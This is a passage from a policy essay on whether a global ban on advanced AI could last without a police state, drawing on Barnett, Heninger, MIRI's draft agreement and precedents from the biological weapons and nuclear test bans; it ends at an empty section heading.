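Alexander pointed out that California has more or less banned building houses, which people a hundred years ago would have thought impossible without a "hypercompetent police state". In an email that Astral Codex Ten published, Barnett answered that the US Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, and that critics at the time correctly feared an intrusive expansion of government. More importantly, he said, a ban on AI can't have exceptions, because banning it in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland. I think this answers the housing example,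 but it also makes the ban look more fragile, and it doesn't show that governments would respond by building a police state.

Governments could give up the ban rather than build a police state to enforce it. One reader replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly rather end the pause than accept totalitarianism. Alexander called the worry about a world dictatorship "silly", because global treaties typically fail when countries refuse to sign them or when they don't work. He thinks many ordinary people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops. Barnett responded to his reader that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that governments have grown in size and scope for two centuries. This shows that police states are fairly common, but not that rival governments would agree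 to create one together, let alone for an AI ban.

Alexander makes an exception for a disaster, such as an AI launching nuclear weapons, after which frightened governments might overreact. He also thinks a ban could last without a police state if regulation slowed progress in chips and algorithms so much that AGI never became possible on a laptop. This would surprise him, but he considers it more likely than a global police state. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has made a fuller case for ordinary restraint.

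### Whether the police state would last

A ban enforced by a police state would depend on the survival of a kind of regime that has usually been short-lived. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether that was inherent in totalitarian rule or just luck. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died and that the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat.

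Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because it needs new leaders who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them to avoid falling dangerously far behind, but what they see abroad demoralises them. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to keep up with and no foreign army to fear. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that helps dictators with succession the main technological one.

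The regimes in Caplan's list may therefore be a poor guide to how long a global one would last. North Korea, where power has passed from father to son twice, suggests that even a regime with freer neighbours can solve the problem of succession for a while. A reader commenting on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that most dictators get rid of anyone as ruthless as themselves, so a milder person takes over when they die, but a ruling family can choose an equally brutal heir. Another reader wasn't convinced that families are good at choosing such heirs.

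Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within the next thousand years and then lasts for a thousand or more at 5%, a figure he quoted on Econlib (2008). He made clear that this was a guess and warned readers against taking it too seriously. The figure combines the chance that such a government appears with the chance that it endures, so it isn't an estimate of how long one would last if it existed. A regime with a constant yearly risk of failure would have to keep that risk below about 0.07% to have even odds of lasting a thousand years.

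He also described a "particularly scary" future in which people use exaggerated fears of doomsday to justify a world government that then turns totalitarian. Barnett's worry about AI bans is a special case of this. Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the ban, just as decades of communist rule still affect politics in the former East Germany.

Even a police state that lasted a thousand years might not keep the ban that long. Its rulers could forbid everyone else to build AGI and then build it themselves, and nobody could inspect them. They would have a strong motive to do so, because an AI that never died and never lost faith in the regime could solve Caplan's succession problem, and one that watched everybody would be useful long before that. Without foreign rivals they might be in less of a hurry, and some might fear that an AGI would threaten their own power. But Khrushchev and Deng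 both relaxed policies that their predecessors had killed to defend. Under a world government, one successor who thought differently about AI could end the moratorium everywhere at once.

### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, accept that a government could abuse their plan, since it centralises AI hardware, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. But most people would never encounter these controls. Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would watch the larger clusters and the small pool of people able to do frontier research. The plan relies mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to monitor these researchers.

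As precedents, they also cite the US government's extensive surveillance programmes, export controls on sensitive technology, inspections of nuclear facilities and restrictions on what scientists may publish about nuclear weapons. Sharing control among several countries, defining the new powers narrowly and making their use transparent could reduce the risk of abuse further. This is a good answer to the claim that a ban needs Bostrom's freedom tags from the first day, though it would reassure AI researchers much less than people whose work has nothing to do with AI.

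Scher and colleagues add that continuing without a ban carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than imposing one. On the present course, they expect a private company, perhaps together with a government, to build superintelligence, and between one and ten people to control it. If the AI obeyed them, those people might gain economic and military power that nobody could ever take away. This argument could well be a reason to prefer a ban, but it would help a ban last only if voters who believed it put up with more intrusive enforcement.

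Their reply doesn't solve Barnett's long-run problem, as they largely concede. They say algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the same assurance, and the limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. The permitted scale of training would also have to fall. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is the amount Barnett thinks will eventually be enough for human-level AI.

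This is why the agreement also restricts research. If the restrictions work, the computation needed for AGI falls more slowly, and inspectors can keep watching a few thousand people and some large buildings. If they don't, the agreement moves towards the world that Barnett describes. A single discovery could speed this up, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone produced roughly two years' worth of progress. Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions might have to cover other approaches to AI if those began to look promising, so the number of people to watch could grow over the decades even if a government wanted to keep it small.

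That slide ends with ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor those, and they call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. Barnett would accept a global police state only if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. Since the leading advocates of the ban and one of its best-known critics both object to the surveillance it would then require, governments seem more likely to let the ban lapse than to build a police state to enforce it.

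## The view that ordinary restraint could hold

Governments might be able to keep the ban without building a police state. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger (2023), replies to Barnett and Belrose that regulation sometimes stops progress in one industry while the rest of society carries on. Heninger was then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop.

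Heninger thinks ordinary regulation could restrain AI as it did nuclear power in the United States. No reactor started there after 1978 was completed until 2023, because regulators kept tightening the safety rules until new plants cost too much to build. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen, he suggests, might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state to be the cause. He doesn't claim that AI will be restrained by default, because bans on frightening technologies work only after a concerted effort, but he thinks ordinary institutions can make that effort.

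### Three resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Heninger investigated three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering and the deliberate infection of volunteers to test vaccines.

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, according to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023). As a result, the United States forgoes tens of billions of dollars a year and burns more fossil fuels, which kill thousands or tens of thousands of people through air pollution. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended this or whether the regulator had no incentive to get plants built.

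Italy is a better example of restraint surviving a challenge. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. In 2008 they elected a government that called this a terrible mistake and began planning new reactors, but in a 2011 referendum 94% of voters rejected the plan. The Fukushima accident a few months earlier contributed to that result.

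AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits about a thousand times larger by mid-century. In March 2023 Heninger found no outdoor experiments under way, and opponents had stopped the two attempted since 2010. Governments won't use the technology without better evidence that it is safe, but opposition to experiments prevents scientists from collecting it. An AI moratorium that required proof of safety could last for the same reason.

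Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, drew general lessons from the three cases in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks such restraint works partly because regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and little credit if it goes well. An AI regulator in that position would have little reason to end a pause.

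### Why it might not take a world government

Heninger argues that regulation in one country can stop an industry's progress almost everywhere. Most of an industry's innovation comes from one or a few cities, and depends on capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. If regulation shuts down one of these clusters, the cluster typically doesn't reappear abroad. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, because the copier already knows that it works. Preventing an invention should therefore take much less force than preventing its spread.

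This argument was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now. Axios reported that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, a ban would have to prevent AGI from spreading. Even if he is wrong, a foreign laboratory has much more working AI to copy than it had in 2023.

Heninger accepts that AI differs from his other cases, since people can research it remotely, copy it as software and perhaps make enormous profits from it. He replies that governments can regulate researchers where they live, and that most proposals regulate hardware. He also doubts that politicians can tell the promise of AGI from ordinary hype, so it may tempt them less than economists expect. That last reply looks weaker now that an American president wants to encourage superintelligence.

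A society would also have to tolerate life without AGI. Alexander gave at least a 50% chance that, without AI, people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Voters who agreed with him would have a strong reason to end the ban. Heninger thinks the dangers Alexander lists are real but much less likely than he thinks. He expects the median person to be much wealthier in 100 years even without AGI, and notes that the information sector, including traditional media, makes up only 5.5% of American GDP.

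Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people can also coordinate without a treaty. Many people think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would seem weird. Countries with quite different cultures have also become cautious about the same technologies, including human genetic modification, without explicitly agreeing to. And if nearly everyone believed that AGI would kill its makers, they would not want to build it.

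Grace suspects that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This shows how long people can neglect something valuable, but it is weaker evidence that they would hold back from AGI, because several of the world's richest companies are already trying to build it.

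### Maas's list

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, assembled the largest collection of cases, a list of about 160 candidate examples of technological delay, restraint or abandonment. It includes decisions that states or companies made alone, decisions they coordinated, and restraint that others imposed on them. Maas rated each case for the strength of the restraint and for how well its lessons carry over to AGI. He calls the ratings subjective and warns that many of the cases need "much further analysis".

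*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives very mixed examples. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom. English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

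Only some of these cases involve the kind of restraint a moratorium needs. The weavers went without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it, not because they decided against it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. The longest deliberate case in the essay is Japan's ban on firearms, which Maas says lasted 250 years, but it was hardly ordinary restraint, since the military government behind it had closed the country to most foreigners.

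Maas thinks treaties, public opinion or genuine concern about risk explain only "a few" of the cases of restraint. But he argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they forget the weapons that states considered but never built. He is cautious about AI, because restraint has been easier when a technology needed years of work before it made any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he found these conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike has probably grown since then, but the profits have also arrived.

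### How a ban could weaken the threat to itself

In arguing for surveillance, Barnett assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving while the ban is in force. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as capital and talent move to other industries.

A company pays for research into better training methods because it hopes to sell a better model. If the law forbids the better model, the research no longer pays, and investors put their money elsewhere. Researchers take other jobs and students choose other subjects. After a few decades, most of the people who know how to manage a very large training run will have retired. The computation needed for AGI stops falling, so the ban gets no harder to enforce.

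Something like this happened to nuclear power. The cost of a new technology normally falls by a roughly constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles, and Korzekwa says reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Plants stayed expensive, which discouraged new orders. Heninger adds that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970.

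A simple model shows how much depends on the speed of the decline. Even without a ban, algorithms couldn't keep improving forever at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, because after 50 years a training run that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take one or two. Suppose that a ban makes the pace of progress halve every T years. Then the total progress made under the ban, however long it lasts, is equivalent to

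T ÷ ln 2

years of progress at the old pace. If the pace halves every two years, researchers will only ever make about 2.9 years' worth, which reduces the computation needed by a factor of 24. If it halves every five years, they make 7.2 years' worth, and the factor is about 2,800. A training run that now needs 10,000 chips would then need about four. Talent and money would have to leave very quickly for the ban to be easy to enforce in the long run.

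If the law limited only computation, companies might not leave the field. With a fixed limit on FLOP, a better algorithm would be one of the few legal ways to make a better product, so they might spend more on algorithms than they do now. To make that work unprofitable, governments would have to limit what AI can do, or ban the research itself, as MIRI's draft does. Korzekwa is unsure whether work on permitted systems would teach developers what they need to build dangerous ones. A secret state programme could run without customers, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Sales of phones and games would still pay for some progress in chips.

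Researchers might also find it hard to revive an abandoned field. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation, notes that technologies with an early lead tend to attract more work, often for accidental reasons, while others remain undeveloped. But he adds that scientists can probably discover the same basic regularities of nature by many paths, in which case closing one would only delay them.

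### People who want AGI never to exist

Restraint can last without much force only if someone keeps defending it, and many of the best-known supporters of a ban want it to end one day. But Stop AI, a non-violent civil resistance group, wants governments to permanently ban AGI, which it defines as AI smarter than humans. The group wants to prevent human extinction, mass job loss and other problems, and it believes that human thought should always keep its leading place.

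That last reason supports a permanent ban much better than the other two. Scientists might one day show that AGI won't kill anyone, and governments might find a way to support people who lose their jobs. But neither would satisfy someone who objects to machines outthinking people at all.

Stop AI says it "exercises the will of the people", and cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. In the same poll, 76% wanted to prevent AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities, but people who wanted only a delay would also give that answer. In a later poll, which accompanied the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. These polls show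 wide support for a delay, but they don't show that most Americans want it to be permanent.

Others who warn about AGI are harder to classify. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* reports the philosopher and historian Émile Torres's argument that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. That is a reason never to build it only if nobody can ever remove the danger. *The choice before us*, the last chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, calls on people to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence. As a comparison, it notes that 40,000 years ago our ancestors shared ice-age Europe with other intelligent minds, which died out at least partly because of us. A later generation could reopen a gate if it no longer found the comparison convincing.

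### How far the record reaches

Heninger and AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted, so their lists can't show how often resistance works. A reader of Heninger's post listed some failures: alcohol prohibition, the war on drugs, online piracy and China's attempt to keep silk production to itself. The reader suggested that these things were easier to make in secret, and with fewer resources, than nuclear power. AGI currently resembles nuclear power in this respect, but it would be more like piracy if training became cheap enough.

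Some of the successes have also ended or were only partial. Scientists proposed geoengineering in 1974, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, but a taboo discouraged them from publishing on it. In 2006 the eminent scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and within three years annual papers rose from one or two to more than 50. American utilities started building reactors again in 2013, after a gap of 35 years. Researchers still deliberately infected volunteers in at least 60 trials between 1970 and 2018. None of this much weakened the restraint that remained, but a single successful AGI project would defeat the purpose of an AI ban.

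The rewards were also different. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, and a drug company can test a vaccine without infecting anyone on purpose. Generating a fifth of America's electricity with nuclear power instead of coal would save about $16 billion a year in direct costs, in a market worth about $400 billion. Korzekwa's biggest reason for doubt is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value in these cases, so nobody knows how strongly any company or government was tempted. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would give developers a stronger reason to resist or break a ban.

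Even a perfect record of restraint would be weak evidence that a moratorium could last indefinitely. If people had resisted ten independent technologies for 50 years each without a failure, the record would cover 500 years in total. With a yearly failure risk of 0.6%, a record that good would still occur about 5% of the time, so it wouldn't be enough to rule out a risk that high with confidence. A moratorium with that risk would have a 55% chance of lasting a century and a 0.2% chance of lasting a millennium.

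The people who make this case mostly don't claim that a moratorium would last forever. Grace writes that "you probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever" and finds it wild to suppose that halted AI research would never restart. She also complains that people treat any delay short of forever as worthless. Heninger says that most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. He considers this evidence useful for thinking about pauses of 100 years, but much less useful for 1,000.

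He offers a model instead of examples for the longer period. People build an institution that lasts a generation, then have to convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. If they fail, he argues, a police state will collapse as surely as an ordinary regulator, because not even its elite will believe in it. He may well be right that the regulator has the better chance of lasting 1,000 years, but that chance could still be tiny.

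## What the bans on biological weapons and nuclear tests show

Heninger's cases mostly concern what governments did to their own industries. A worldwide moratorium on AI would also have to bind rival governments that distrust each other, and the closest precedents for that are arms-control treaties. The ban on biological weapons has been in force since 1975, but one of its founders violated it on a huge scale from the start. The full ban on nuclear test explosions has never entered into force, yet nearly every government has complied with it for 30 years.

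### The biological weapons treaty and the programme inside it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or keep microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. They must also destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful uses. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) notes that no independent body can inspect the members. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it.

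The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made vaccines and medicines and secretly worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its height in the late 1980s. By his account they turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, and a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of being ordered to. Other specialists have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but there is little doubt that the programme was the largest in history. Alibek also said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same.

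Outsiders learned about the Soviet programme through an accident and a defector. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. In January 1984 the US government first formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, according to the State Department's annual compliance report (2025). Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Soviet leaders still denied it. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, confirmed its existence in April 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

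American officials believe that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that it still has an offensive programme. They point to expensive renovations at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. They also accuse North Korea of running "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that they repeated earlier complaints about what China has failed to disclose. They are less certain about Iran, because they have trouble telling its lawful medical research from work the convention forbids.

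These accusations come from one government, which was wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. Russia denies having a programme. Nobody outside Russia can verify either account, because its military laboratories remain closed to foreigners more than 30 years after Yeltsin's admission.

The convention still has value. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from its meetings, credits it in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) with a major part in an "underlying success": biological weapons never became widespread, though many commentators had feared they would. If the American accusations against Russia and North Korea are right and every other member complies, 187 of the 189 members are keeping their promise, which is a very good result for a ban meant to make a weapon rare.

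A treaty's age is a poor measure of how long countries have obeyed it. The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect, yet no country has withdrawn in the convention's 51 years in force. Counting only withdrawals would therefore make its yearly risk of failure look extremely low. The Soviet Union had no reason to withdraw, since membership barely constrained it and leaving would have alarmed other countries. A government that wanted to build AGI in secret would have the same reason to stay in an AI ban and keep praising it.

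### Fifty years without inspectors

In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a protocol to add legally binding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and no other draft followed. American officials argued that the inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. They had a point, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment.

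The deadlock lasted 21 years. In 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification again, along with six other topics. Many delegates hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force, according to CBW Events, but it didn't. A session in February 2026 made only "modest progress", Guthrie wrote in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of a draft report, and they had one more session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December, to complete it.

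That percentage overstates the talks' progress. On verification, the delegates were negotiating only which questions a future working group might discuss and whether any resulting arrangement could be legally binding, so even complete success in December wouldn't start any inspections. The group also works by consensus, which lets any member block the whole report, and Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had recently raised objections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

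An AI ban would probably need inspectors from the first day. Once a treaty is in force without them, some members may have something to hide, and under a consensus rule they can block later attempts to add them. MIRI's draft agreement avoids this by including monitoring from the start and limiting the number of governments that must consent to a change.

### The moratorium that collapsed in 1961

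Restraint on nuclear testing began with an informal, unverified moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, each by its own announcement, while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium lasted two years and ten months, and testing then resumed before the treaty of 1963, though short histories sometimes omit this.

The moratorium on nuclear tests had weakened before the Soviet Union ended it. France, which wasn't part of the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. President Eisenhower had already declared that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and on 1 September it began a large series of tests. It could hardly have prepared them in a day or two, so it must have been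 preparing during the moratorium. In October it set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded, about 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Three years of waiting had given weapons designers a backlog of ideas to try rather than a habit of restraint. An AI moratorium that collapsed might produce a similar rush, which Barnett's compute overhang would make possible.

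### From the open air to underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, attributes the treaty to protests over the tests' effects on health and the environment. The negotiators had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but from a distance these were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted about seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. The two sides could not agree, so they banned only the explosions that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

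Parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty continued to test underground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. France and China never joined and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty therefore greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. A compute threshold could have a similar effect if developers stopped training very large models and put the same money and talent into routes to AGI that stayed under the limit.

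No party to the Partial Test Ban has been confirmed to have carried out an atmospheric test in the treaty's 63 years, but one is suspected of it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. Many specialists suspect that Israel, which had joined the treaty, tested a bomb there, possibly with South African help. Neither government has admitted it. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House judged that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and suggested that a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite. The treaty has stayed in force even though the question remains unresolved.

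### A test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to end nuclear testing everywhere. It covers civilian explosions as well as military ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. This closes a loophole that India used in 1974, when it called its first test peaceful. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, chosen because they had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, have all ratified it.

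The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The ratifications include only 35 of the 44 countries that must ratify before the treaty can take effect. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

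The rule gives each of the 44 countries a veto. The drafters chose it because no nuclear power wanted to be bound while a rival stayed free. Anyone drafting an AI ban would face the same choice. If every country capable of building AGI had to ratify the ban before it took effect, one refusal could delay it for 30 years. If it took effect without some of them, its members would have to either stop while their competitors carried on or find a way to coerce those competitors into stopping too.

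Most governments have nevertheless behaved as if the test-ban treaty were in force. Among the five countries that tested before 1970, the last acknowledged explosion was China's in July 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty, so they broke no commitment under it, although the Security Council had ordered North Korea to stop after its first test. No nuclear explosion has been confirmed in the past nine years, the longest gap since 1945.

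The success of a moratorium on AGI couldn't be measured in the same way. If the aim in 1996 had been that nobody should ever explode another nuclear weapon, the ban would have failed in under two years, because of countries that had never agreed to it and that the leading powers had been unable to stop.

### The threat to resume testing

The testing moratorium is now under more strain than at any time since 1996. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy handles nuclear testing, and that it was unclear whether the president meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests. Later statements by his vice-president and defence secretary didn't clarify this.

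In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, interpreted the order as calling for explosive tests. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ready to match the secret low-yield tests it accused Russia and China of conducting. His main evidence was a small seismic event on 22 June 2020 that he attributed to China's old test site at Lop Nur. He thought China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion, and satellite images showed no unusual activity.

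By March the government had still made no decision. According to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the government hadn't settled what a testing programme would look like. He didn't rule out underground explosions, and said that secret foreign tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

Since then the Americans have made some effort to find out whether others are cheating. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. NNSA (2026) stressed that the experiment was non-nuclear. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects it with the muffled explosions that China is supposed to have carried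 out. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was seeking to exchange site visits with China.

*The CTBT at 30* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, reported that as of October no state was openly violating the treaty and nobody had independently confirmed the American charges. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, thought a single resumed test would probably set off a chain of tests by other states. He has campaigned for the treaty for many years, but the events of 1961 support his prediction.

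The dispute over whether China tested at Lop Nur in 2020 shows that a moratorium could end without anyone cheating. If China didn't test, an unfounded suspicion has still brought the United States closer to testing than at any time in three decades. Weak verification therefore raises the yearly risk of failure in two ways, because real violations go unnoticed and honest governments can't prove their innocence. An AI ban would face both problems, and a government that wanted to leave could use a rumour about a hidden data centre as an excuse.

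### What compliance cost

Both bans required the strongest countries to give up something they could do without. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, they can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet leadership also had nuclear weapons but still chose to build a biological weapons programme, so having a good substitute for a weapon doesn't guarantee that a country will give it up.

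Complying with a ban on nuclear tests may even have benefited the United States. It had carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, so it had more data than any other country. It could maintain its existing warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The five older nuclear powers all consider such experiments lawful. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists agreed that if the United States went back to full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. A ban that halts a race favors the country that is ahead, and India and North Korea, which had carried out few tests or none when the treaty opened, stayed out.

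A freeze on AI might suit the United States for a similar reason while it has the best models. But American companies would give up far more than generals did in 1972 or 1996. Anthrax bombs had no commercial market, whereas AGI could bring economic growth and scientific discoveries as well as military power.

A ban on advanced AI would also leave less satisfactory substitutes than the ban on nuclear tests did. Governments wanted nuclear tests mainly to be sure that their weapons worked, and simulations gave them most of that assurance without an explosion. The AI systems that a ban allowed could do much useful work, perhaps enough to satisfy most businesses, but they couldn't fully replace AGI, because a system that could do everything a person can do would itself be AGI. As the permitted systems improved, they would become better substitutes but also get closer to what the ban forbids.

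### What outsiders could see

The nuclear test ban has a monitoring network to detect explosions. More than 90% of its 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. The network detects seismic waves, sound waves in the ocean, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. It was unfinished in 2006 but still detected North Korea's first test, which most estimates put at less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

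Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, told the Kommersant journalist Elena Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that it can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere on Earth. That is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb and half the 1,000 tonnes its designers had aimed for. He expects the network to become more sensitive, but says it will never register explosions with a yield close to zero, which the treaty also forbids. Those would require on-site inspections, which the treaty doesn't allow until it enters into force, though about 250 specialists have rehearsed one in Namibia. Russia has withdrawn its ratification but still operates its 32 stations and sends the data to Vienna.

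Biological weapons give off no such signal. Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind real pharmaceutical work. A dangerous collection can also be very small. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) mentions thousands of vials, some labelled as pathogens, found in a private home in California.

AI development is currently harder to detect than a nuclear test but easier to detect than work on biological weapons. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but from the outside a training run looks much like any other heavy use of chips, just as a fermenter growing anthrax looks like one making vaccine. Inspectors would need to enter the data centre or have monitoring devices on the chips. The record on inspections is discouraging, because governments accepted both bans decades ago and still have not let outsiders in to check.

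Nuclear tests have also become easier to detect over time, because instruments have improved while a bomb of a given size still releases as much energy as it did in 1945. AI projects may become harder to detect, because they may need fewer chips. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years.

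### What a single violation does

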